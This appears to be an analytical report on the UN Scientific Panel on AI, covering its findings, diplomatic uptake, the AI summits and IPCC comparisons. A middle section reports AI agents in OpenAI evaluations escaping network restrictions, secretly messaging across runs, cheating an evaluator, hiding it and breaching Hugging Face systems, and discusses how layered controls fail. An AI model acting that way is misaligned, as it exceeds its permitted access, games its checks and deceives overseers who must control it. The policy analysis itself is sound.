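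The findings on misuse are more concrete, because some of the harm has already happened. Criminals have used AI in cyberattacks, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are circulating more often. The Panel expects that more advanced systems may let novices do damage in fields such as biotechnology and finance. It says developers have the most power to limit misuse when they keep a model on their own servers, though it calls even that "currently insufficient". If a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download the model and retrain it to remove its protections, and the company has almost no way to intervene.

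Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English, and developers may not have designed their protections for local patterns of use. The Panel gives the example of an AI-assisted scam in East Africa that uses mobile payments and local languages. If the Panel is right, people in poorer countries are less well protected when they use the same products. This seems particularly important for the General Assembly, where delegates often treat safety as a concern for rich countries and access as a concern for poor ones.

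#### Confidence and disagreement

The executive summary uses ordinary words such as "may", "can" and "likely" to express confidence, rather than giving each finding a defined level of confidence as the IPCC does. This makes a sentence like "the gap may lead to catastrophic outcomes" hard to use, because one member of the Panel could sign it believing the chance is 2% and another believing it is 40%.

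The Panel's 40 members declare their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings (they presumably meant "unanimous"), and no member has to endorse every point. This allowed people with very different specialities to finish a report in four months. But the Panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and a minister who reads that models are capable of "active deception" cannot tell whether all 40 members agreed or a few had serious doubts.

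When studies conflict, the Panel sometimes reports both and explains the difference. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the results could also differ because the researchers used different methods or studied different periods.

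### Evidence that may come too late

The Panel's best-known idea is what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. One reason is that researchers finish studying a model after companies have replaced it, so the results are out of date. The other is that some harms are irreversible. For example, the clearest proof that an AI system can permanently escape human control would be a system that did, and no regulation would help by then.

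Faster research would help with the delay. If the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows between three and eight times from one annual report to the next. The Panel's thematic briefs are partly a response to this. Faster research helps less with irreversible harm, where governments have to decide how much to do before anyone has proof. The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and leaves the decision to governments.

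The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report used the same term but gave equal weight to the opposite mistake, noting that if governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. The Panel's version mentions only the danger of acting late. Both versions are compatible with the facts, but the Panel's makes action sound more urgent, and others quickly drew that conclusion. When the Panel's report came out, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), and the Panel's press release quoted him urging leaders to act "without delay" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). He is free to say so because the rule against prescribing policy applies to the Panel and not to him.

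An example of this delay came almost immediately. On 1 July, the Panel described AI systems that broke safety instructions in laboratories. AI agents at OpenAI had already been getting around the company's restrictions since May, but the public did not yet know about it.

### The September brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on a breach of Hugging Face, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions and exchanged messages between test runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing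 Human Control* states that no human directed the individual steps. The known damage was limited. Scientific American reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data.

The Panel defines loss of control in the usual way, as a situation where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. To explain how that could happen, it distinguishes two kinds of failure in a passage quoted by Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. An ordinary AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and developers can often fix this by making the system more competent. In the other kind, misalignment, a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what the user intended. Making such a system more competent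 can make matters worse, because it gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio says that humans could lose control when three conditions coincide: an AI system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. All three, he says, came together at OpenAI "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Panel drew several further conclusions:

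- Stopping the agents this time does not show that humans can keep control of more capable ones, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do.
- Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions.
- Failures can cross company and national borders, and no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.
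- AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of corporate governance.

The last point is politically sensitive because collective security is the Security Council's responsibility. The Panel made the point tentatively, but *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that AI safety "must" no longer be treated as only a corporate matter.

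### What one incident can show

The OpenAI agents broke into real systems during a test that the company had set up to measure their hacking skills. The incident is a counterexample to the argument sceptics could make before 2026, that AI systems broke safety rules only in experiments researchers had set up to provoke them. OpenAI has accepted much of this reading, calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying that capable agents can now work around technical controls if the safeguards are insufficient.

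The case also shows that several protections can fail together. The brief lists network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Engineers combine layers of protection, known as defence in depth, on the assumption that one layer will catch what another misses. If four layers each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. But if an agent understands all four and plans around them, or if the same careless team built them all, the rate could be much closer to one in ten. The breach is a good reason not to assume that layers fail independently, although it does not reveal the true rate.

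One case cannot show how often such incidents happen, because companies rarely publish how many similar tests took place without trouble. The breach also reveals little about products on the market, because the lack of guardrails in this test was partly deliberate, according to Hindustan Times. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies involved, though METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently. The Panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

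The hardest question is what caused the breach. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that OpenAI failed, not the system, and that the brief shifts blame from the company to the model. They say harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and barely enforces the rules. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism does not come from a longtime opponent of the project.

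The two explanations overlap. The Panel calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it also says in the brief that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment. Better security would probably have kept the agents inside their test environment, but it would not have stopped them from cheating there, and a company that sells agents to hospitals and banks cannot keep them in a sealed environment. Carelessness therefore explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they were breaking the rules.

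Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point about language. The Panel says in the brief that words like "goal" and "cheat" are only shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere it suggests that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group. The agents did produce text about a "sacrifice", but it is an open question whether such text reveals why a system acted as it did. The Panel conceded in July that researchers still need to ensure that a model's written reasoning is faithful. The finding that the agents' actions served a goal nobody had assigned does not depend on this text, but claims that they knowingly broke the rules depend on it much more.

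The February edition of the International AI Safety Report said that current systems could not yet pose a full loss-of-control risk, which is probably consistent with the brief. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents for some weeks but eventually stopped them. The breach therefore met part of the Panel's definition for a limited time. That is more than most experts had seen outside a laboratory, but still far from a system that nobody can stop.

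### When does listing options become prescribing?

The Panel says that the brief reviews options from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity "rather than issuing recommendations". Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* lists tighter limits on the tools an agent can use, activity logs, behaviour monitoring and emergency kill switches. The press release adds incident reporting and independent scrutiny. According to Tucker and colleagues, the brief also discusses civil liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause, and the role insurers could play.

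Many readers took these options as demands. Digital Trends introduced its list as what the Panel "wants". Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) comes from UN News, so even the UN's own journalists treated the brief as a call for action.

They had some reason to, because when experts describe a danger and then name five remedies, readers will naturally take the remedies as advice, whatever the disclaimer says. A list that starts from aviation and nuclear power also suggests that AI belongs with industries under strict state supervision, a comparison that a government wanting light regulation would reject. Tucker and colleagues object from the other side. They think the Panel steers governments towards technical fixes but, when it discusses liability, dwells on difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one company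 to cover.

But a report that named no measures would hardly be relevant to policy. Governments can't weigh an emergency shutdown system if nobody tells them whether one exists or works. Take whistleblower channels, which let employees report dangers without going through their managers. "Some airlines have such channels" is a fact, and "such channels bring hidden incidents to light" is a claim that researchers can test. "Governments should require AI companies to have them" is a prescription, because it also depends on how much secrecy, cost and disruption a society will accept. An assessor can write the first two sentences and leave the third to ministers. Similarly, experts can assess whether a kill switch would stop an agent that has copied itself to other computers, but evidence alone cannot settle who should have the authority to use it.

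On balance, naming these measures does not by itself break the rule. The Panel gets closer to breaking it when it presents one side's difficulties in more detail than the other's, or leaves out the option of doing nothing. A fair list would give the drawbacks and likely failures of every measure, including technical ones. The clearest prescription is in the press release, where Panel member Qinghua Lu says, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". She was speaking for herself, but most people who heard of the brief probably did so through the press release and the news stories based on it.

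The Panel also has to enforce the rule against prescriptive briefs itself, because neither the UN nor its member states approve the text before publication. A government that considers a brief too prescriptive can complain only after it is published. Its strongest remedy comes in 2029, when the members' terms end and the General Assembly appoints the next Panel.

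## How a report's findings reach a diplomatic text

A finding of the Scientific Panel has to pass through two annual meetings, a summary written by two ambassadors and a round of negotiations between governments before it can appear in a text that all UN members adopt. At every stage, somebody can leave it out or soften it. The last stage is the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, which cannot start before September 2027.

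### The official route

Governments started narrowing the Panel's possible findings before it existed. A June 2025 draft of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 limited the resolution itself to non-military AI. The next draft, of 17 July, extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and the adopted resolution kept this wording.

Panel members then soften the findings themselves when they look for wording they can all accept. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, Ressa told governments that they would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). Bengio added that any member could have refused to sign off at the end, and the report would then have recorded the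 disagreement. One member could not veto the majority's view, and nobody refused. A government could therefore not have stopped a finding by pressuring a single member, although that member could have argued for milder wording in the weeks before sign-off.

The next step is the briefing, where states can comment but decide nothing. The June briefing took place twelve days before the report came out. More than 30 delegations spoke, but the United States did not. South Korea's delegate asked to see the report before Geneva. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 (a bloc of 134 developing countries), asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China also wanted such recommendations. India belongs to the G77 and endorsed its statement, but urged the Panel to avoid policy prescription and to give opportunities as much attention as risks. Bengio agreed with India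 that recommendations were not the Panel's role, because they would quickly politicise it.

The Panel then presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics, so they can decide whether a finding gets its own session, and afterwards they write a summary. The General Assembly did not require governments to approve the summary, so no government can veto a sentence in it. Because no government has agreed to it, anyone who dislikes a passage can later treat it as the opinion of two ambassadors. Co-chairs who want every delegation to recognise its own views in the summary will probably play down the points on which delegations disagreed.

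Governments negotiate for the first time at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* names Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs. They took up the role in October 2026. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because paragraph 8 of the resolution requires them to hold consultations between governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. If they follow the Assembly's usual practice of consensus, any determined government can hold out for vaguer wording. The resolution contains no instructions for what to do if governments fail to agree.

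Paragraph 8 also lists the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders as material the co-chairs should take into account, but it doesn't list the Panel's reports. Diplomats can still bring up the reports, and the first full annual report will be recent in May. But a finding that the Geneva co-chairs left out of their summary is at a disadvantage, because someone has to reintroduce it.

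The common understandings then serve as "an input" to the review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. States may use, rewrite or ignore them, and whatever they adopt will most likely be another nonbinding text. At the same review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. A displeased government could therefore bargain over the Panel's future as well as the wording, well before the members' terms end in 2029. Governments can also apply pressure through funding, because the Panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. At the June briefing, Bengio asked states to keep paying for meetings in person, after a retreat in Madrid had helped the members finish on time.

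A shorter route is for a member state to put a finding into its own draft resolution at the Assembly's autumn session, which any member state can do. Paragraph 9 also encourages UN agencies to use the Panel's work when they help countries build AI skills, which requires no negotiation. For example, a UN agency could change a training course to reflect the finding that models are less safe in languages with little online text, long before diplomats agree on how to word it.

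### Five degrees of uptake

When people say that governments have "taken up" a report, they can mean anything from a polite reference to a change in how companies behave. The scale below divides this range into five degrees.

| Degree | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | A text names the report | The reference itself |
| Shared premise | Governments state the finding as true in their own voice | An agreed text containing the finding, ideally accepted by governments that used to dispute it |
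| New commitment | Somebody promises to do something they had not promised before | A named actor and an action that others can check, compared with earlier promises |
| Law | A treaty in force, a binding Security Council decision or a domestic statute contains the commitment | Ratifications or the published law |
| Changed conduct | Governments or companies act differently | Records from before and after, and a reason to think they would not have changed anyway |

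The Panel's report finds that developers largely test the safety of their own models. If ministers "take note of" the report, they mention it without expressing approval or disapproval, under UN usage. If they write that self-testing is not enough, they accept the finding as a premise. If they promise to have outsiders test every advanced model before release, they make a new commitment, and a statute requiring such tests would make it law. Conduct changes when outside testers get access and a company delays a release because of what the testers found.

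The degrees do not have to come in this order. A company might hire outside testers because its insurers insist, even if no government has asked for it. A parliament can also pass a law that nobody enforces.

The hardest part is showing that the report influenced the diplomatic text. If the Panel warns about something in July and governments adopt nearly the same words the next spring, the Panel may have persuaded them, or both may have drawn on an older text. UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) introduced the Geneva meeting with a phrase close to one in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Assembly had also made "robust human oversight" one of the Dialogue's topics in August 2025, so a minister who used those words in Geneva may have taken them from the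 agenda rather than from the Panel's report.

Governments can also influence the International AI Safety Report. Their nominees comment on its drafts, so a phrase that appears in both the report and a declaration may have come from the governments.

Even a direct citation can misidentify where a finding came from. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica, who co-chaired the Geneva session on safe AI, cited the Panel's preliminary assessment for the finding that 118 countries have no real part in the main discussions of AI governance. The Panel may well have repeated the number, but the UN's advisory body had published it in 2024, so it would be a mistake to count the citation as evidence of the Panel's influence.

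An unusual detail that appears in both a report and a diplomatic text is better evidence that the text drew on the report than a common phrase is, because the two are less likely to share it by coincidence. Successive drafts of the text are better evidence still, if the finding appears in them only after the report is published. So are negotiators' recollections, although negotiators have reasons to exaggerate what they achieved.

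### What speakers took up in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first full Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations. The delegations had received the Panel's report five days earlier, and many of their speeches must have been largely written before anyone in the ministry had read it. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* had warned against "two days of scripted national statements".

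In the session on safe AI, panellists had three minutes each for their opening answers, and speakers' microphones switched off automatically when their time ran out. A researcher from an Indian centre for responsible AI could not get a visa at short notice, so a colleague presented her proposal for reporting AI incidents.

The first scientific warning Guterres presented in the opening plenary, transcribed in United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, concerned loss of control. He said that AI systems now act online "with less and less human oversight" and that institutions built for machines that follow commands are not ready for "machines that decide". The next day the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that links the world's postal services, repeated the finding that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. Its representative credited the Panel and concluded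 that people must remain accountable when a system holds or clears a parcel, and that designers must build in oversight from the start. The agency accepted the finding as a premise, in its own field and for its own reasons. But neither Guterres nor the Postal Union can accept anything on behalf of a government, since both are part of the UN system.

Brazil's delegate said in the same session that humans "must retain final control" over decisions that AI supports or affects. His examples were jobs, credit, healthcare and democratic participation. He wanted a person to be able to overrule a system that refuses somebody a loan, whereas the Panel worries that a system might not obey the person who overrules it. A negotiator could easily cover both concerns with one sentence about human control, which would wrongly suggest agreement on loss of control.

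Governments were more receptive to the finding about testing. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Panel member Bilge Demirköz told the session that the Panel had documented 40 governance models and ethical guidelines, but that hardly anyone tests them, and those who do are the companies that develop the AI systems. France's delegate said that states must "collectively tackle the issue of independent evaluation" of models before their release. Latvia asked for independent testing of high-risk applications throughout their life, and Brazil asked for independent audits. None of the three credited the Panel. Latvia's delegate cited falling public trust, and France's cited models that companies had withdrawn as too dangerous. The Panel may have strengthened their case, but these governments could have made the same requests without it.

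Governments probably find it easier to call for independent testing because it is already familiar from other industries, and a country with no AI industry loses nothing by asking for it. A government that accepts loss of control as a premise has to admit that nobody yet knows how to fix the problem.

The co-chairs' summary was out by early September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

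- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity
- persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harm
- the need for governments, companies and others to cooperate

The four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging do not include loss of control or developers' testing of their own models. The summary also covers discussions outside these areas, so the co-chairs did not necessarily ignore either subject. The fourth area includes a call to "identify areas of possible convergence", so delegations agreed, among other things, to keep looking for agreement.

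Some speakers therefore treated both findings as premises, but the participants as a whole did not. Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva, so a joint commitment was hardly possible.

Governments may first accept independent testing as a child safety measure. In his speech, Guterres proposed an AI child safety pledge that would require child-specific safety tests and independent oversight before a company releases any system that children can use. Child protection is also the only clearly safety-related subject in the four areas. A government that accepts these requirements for a chatbot that befriends twelve-year-olds accepts that a developer's own assurance is not always enough. It would then need a reason to rely on the same developer's assurance alone for a system that can attack a power grid.

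Bogantes Zamora proposed that delegations make progress on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports by the 2027 Dialogue in New York. If the common understandings contain any of these in usable form, the UN process will have moved beyond general premises.

### The AI summits since 2023

The AI summits have a longer record than the UN process. Four have taken place since 2023, and governments had an edition of the International AI Safety Report available at each of the last three.

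At Bletchley Park in November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that substantial risks might arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control", and gave developers of the most capable models a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. Every government that attended signed, but the British hosts had invited only a small part of the UN's membership, and Russia was not there. The main AI powers thus accepted loss of control as a possible risk before the experts whom the summit commissioned began writing their report. A discussion paper on the risks, which the British government had published a week earlier, may have helped.

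A smaller group of like-minded governments and leading companies went further on testing. In a separate statement, which China did not join, they agreed that governments should have a role in testing advanced models so that companies would not be the only ones checking their own work.

The interim edition of the report came out in May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. It said that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, but broadly agreed that existing systems could not cause it. At the summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that went into more detail than the one from Bletchley. It listed among severe risks a system's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. It is unclear how much of this detail came from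 the report. Governments had seen drafts, but diplomats rarely write a ministerial statement in four days, and researchers had been discussing self-copying systems for some time.

Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model. This was new for many of the signatories, and on paper it is still the strongest promise from any of these summits.

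The Seoul commitments do little, however, to reduce the dependence on self-testing, because the companies promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The report was probably not the main source of the commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the summit. The agreement in Seoul mostly extended to other companies what the more cautious ones were already doing.

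Ten governments and the EU also agreed in Seoul to work towards a network of public institutes that study and test AI. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Seema Malhotra, a British minister, told the Geneva session in 2026 that Britain now chairs it. Governments have therefore acted on the testing finding as well as making statements about it. But an institute can test an unreleased model only if the company gives it access or a law gives it the right to test.

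The report's first full edition, published in January 2025, was far more thorough than the interim one, but the declaration from the Paris summit that February reflected less of it. Around 60 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration, which is about inclusive and sustainable AI. It includes "safe" as one adjective in a list, and its signatories merely "note" the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits. The declaration contains no equivalent of the passage on systems that evade oversight.

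The United States and Britain did not sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Yet Britain had organised the first summit and was paying for much of the report's work, so we cannot tell from a missing signature whether a government rejects a report's findings.

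The report's second edition, published about two weeks before the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, contained evidence that models could tell tests from real use. At least 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, China and Britain, whose absence had mattered in Seoul or Paris. The declaration's passage on secure and trusted AI favours voluntary, industry-led measures and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. Like the Paris declaration, it has no passage comparable to Seoul's on loss of control. Several companies separately promised to test their models in more languages, which would fill a gap but leave the testing with the developers.

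Between 2023 and 2026 the evidence on loss of control grew, but the governments' joint texts said less and less about it. Longer guest lists, hosts with different priorities and, after January 2025, a US government openly hostile to new rules explain this better than the state of the science does. A host who wants 88 governments to sign a text has to write one that all of them can accept, and the co-chairs in New York will face a similar constraint.

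The clearest case of a summit text reaching binding law is the EU AI Act's reuse of wording from the Bletchley Declaration, and it involves no expert report. EU negotiators settled the Act's main points a few weeks after the Bletchley summit. Recital 110, a passage that explains the purpose of the rules, refers to what "international approaches" have identified and then repeats the declaration's wording about unintended issues of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase is unusual enough that coincidence is very unlikely. A recital creates no duty on its own, but this one helps explain which dangers the Act's rules for the most capable models address. Those rules require developers to evaluate their models and reduce serious risks.

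## The IPCC as a model for assessing AI

People who want governments to act on AI research often propose copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, according to bdnews24's *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). After the General Assembly confirmed the members of the Scientific Panel, AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compared what the panel aims to do for AI to the IPCC's role in climate change. Unlike the IPCC, whose member governments approve its main conclusions line by line, the Scientific Panel can publish without any government's approval.

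### How the IPCC writes a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member states and does no research of its own. Instead, scientists volunteer their time to assess published studies. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and ways to limit it. Each group writes a report of a thousand pages or more and a short summary for policymakers.

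Governments take part at several stages:

1. Member governments agree on the outline of each report.
2. Governments and other organisations nominate experts. The IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses the authors from among them.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors write a second draft, and both experts and governments comment.
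5. Government delegates and authors meet and go through the summary line by line.

A full IPCC assessment cycle takes five to seven years. The 2021 physical science report had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 studies and dealt with about 78,000 review comments.

The IPCC also uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely likely" at least 95%. Where it cannot give a probability, it states its confidence on a scale from very low to very high, based on the quality and agreement of the evidence. Readers can therefore see how a judgement changes between reports. In 2001 the IPCC found it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007, found human influence extremely likely to be the main cause in 2013, and in 2021 called it unequivocal that humans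 had warmed the planet.

### What approval buys and what it costs

The IPCC (2024) uses "approval" only for the line-by-line procedure applied to the summary. The report's authors take part so that any change to the summary stays consistent with the full report. Governments "accept" the full report, which means they agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced but do not negotiate its text.

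This work makes it hard for governments to disown the result. Once they have approved a summary, its findings count as facts that all of them recognise, according to dpa's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* (2026). A negotiator can still argue that cutting emissions costs too much, but if he says the warming is natural, the others can ask why his own government agreed to the opposite. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who compared successive versions of the summaries, say that approval builds "joint ownership" of the science. SWP (2025), a German foreign policy institute, describes the IPCC's social function as creating a shared basis of reality.

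Government approval can also soften the wording. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to the strength of the scientists' conclusion that the evidence suggested an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. After a long debate, "appreciable" became "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed graphs from a summary because the graphs sorted countries' emissions by income group, although the full report kept them. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that weakened the message of the 2023 synthesis report.

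Revisions do not always weaken a summary. Mach and colleagues found that review and approval usually make it longer, by at least 17%, and delegates often ask for an explanation or an example from their own region. Governments can also influence the text before the approval meeting, which is their last opportunity to do so. *Politics of approval*, a chapter in a book on how the IPCC writes its reports, traces this influence back to the election of the bureau, the outline and the choice of authors.

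Critics disagree about which way the process biases the results. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that governments with an interest in low estimates had pressured the IPCC, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of the models. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* repeats the opposite charge, that the IPCC exaggerates risks and suffers from groupthink. The examples from Madrid and Berlin fit the first view better, because the delegates of every oil producer would have to approve an exaggeration.

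The most serious drawback has become clear only since 2024. Governments also decide by consensus when reports come out, and they have not agreed on dates for the next three. Most want them by 2028, when the parties to the Paris Agreement will review their progress. According to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026), Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and five other states favour 2029 for the reports on impacts and on limiting emissions. They say a shorter schedule would overload reviewers and exclude scientists from poorer countries. bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), by a scientist who has worked with the IPCC for over three decades, accuses several governments of using the consensus rule to cause delays.

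Both explanations are probably partly true. Kenya, which has no oil industry on the Saudi scale to protect, also asked for more time because its scientists struggle to take unpaid leave for IPCC work. Whatever the motives, a few states have held up the schedule for nearly three years. The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, left in January 2026, and an October meeting in Addis Ababa ended without agreement on dates or a budget. In early December, governments agreed on a 2027 budget of about 10 million Swiss francs. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* reports that opponents of the 2028 date had wanted to fund only part of the work, but gave in after China joined the majority. Governments have deferred the question of dates to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026).

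### Did the reports lead to the climate treaties?

The General Assembly endorsed the new IPCC in December 1988, in resolution 43/53. It asked for a review of the science and for possible responses, including "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". Governments were already considering a treaty before the IPCC had written anything. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) quotes the resolution's wording as a lesson for AI. Nobody has asked the Scientific Panel for elements of an AI treaty, and its mandate would not let it propose any.

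The IPCC's first report, published in 1990, stated with certainty that emissions would warm the planet, but said that unequivocal detection of the human effect was unlikely for another decade or more. That December, the Assembly adopted resolution 45/212, which set up a committee of governments to negotiate what became the 1992 climate convention. This is the best case for a causal link between a scientific report and diplomatic action, because the Assembly had ordered the report partly to prepare for a convention and took the next step within months.

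The report had much less influence on the convention's content. European governments wanted binding limits on emissions and the United States refused, although both had read the same report. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change therefore aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but did not define "dangerous" or set binding limits.

**Kyoto.** In April 1995, the parties to the UN climate convention decided to negotiate targets for industrialised countries. The IPCC finished its second report, with the sentence about a "discernible" human influence, eight months later, so the report cannot have caused that decision. It may have influenced the United States' decision to accept a binding target, since the American negotiator Timothy Wirth cited the IPCC's findings as a reason when he announced it in July 1996. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised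 countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels. The targets came from bargaining, and no scientist had identified a 5% cut as safe. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Its Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty without commitments from developing countries, and no scientific finding could have answered that objection.

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, states committed to holding warming well below 2 °C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. IPCC findings contributed to this goal, as bdnews24 notes, but the 1.5 °C limit was mainly a political achievement of small island states, which feared they would not survive 2 °C of warming. There were still few studies of a 1.5 °C world, and at the same conference governments asked the IPCC to report on it by 2018. In this case, the political commitment led to the scientific work.

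#### The dispute of 2018

That report led to the IPCC's best-known failure with governments. All the governments present approved its summary in South Korea in October 2018, though the United States put on record that it was not endorsing the findings. At the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, two months later, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. Because the conference works by consensus, the four could block that wording, and governments instead welcomed the report's "timely completion".

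The dispute shows the limits of joint ownership. The four governments refused to move the report from a mention to a shared premise for negotiations, on the scale of uptake given earlier. They could do this without denying any sentence they had approved, and nothing in the IPCC's procedure could stop them. *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk* (Civillini, 2024) reports that Saudi Arabia and other fossil fuel producers have opposed strong recognition of IPCC reports on other occasions too.

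The Katowice dispute delayed the report's influence but did not end it. At the Glasgow conference in 2021, governments stated that limiting warming to 1.5 °C required cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, a figure that comes from the 2018 report. Two years later in Dubai, after a review that relied heavily on the next set of IPCC reports, governments agreed for the first time on "transitioning away from fossil fuels".

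#### The advisory opinion of 2025

Some of the strongest legal effects of the IPCC's reports came through the International Court of Justice. In 2023, at the initiative of the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, the General Assembly asked the court what duties states have regarding climate change. The judges met IPCC scientists before the hearings and gave a unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. They relied on the IPCC's reports for the causes and effects of climate change and noted that the participating states agreed these reports were the best available science.

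The court used the science to interpret duties that already existed. Under both customary law and the treaties, states must take reasonable care ("due diligence") to prevent significant harm to the climate system. The care required depends partly on what is known about the danger, so a government that ignores a well-established warning is more likely to breach its duty. The judges also concluded from decisions like the one in Glasgow that the parties had made 1.5 °C the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. The opinion is not binding, but it interprets binding rules, and other courts can follow it.

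The court could probably rely on the IPCC so easily because the governments appearing before it had approved the summaries. A future court asking what governments knew about loss of control could cite the Scientific Panel's reports as evidence of a public warning, but not as evidence that the governments had agreed to the reports.

### The ozone panels: an assessment inside a treaty

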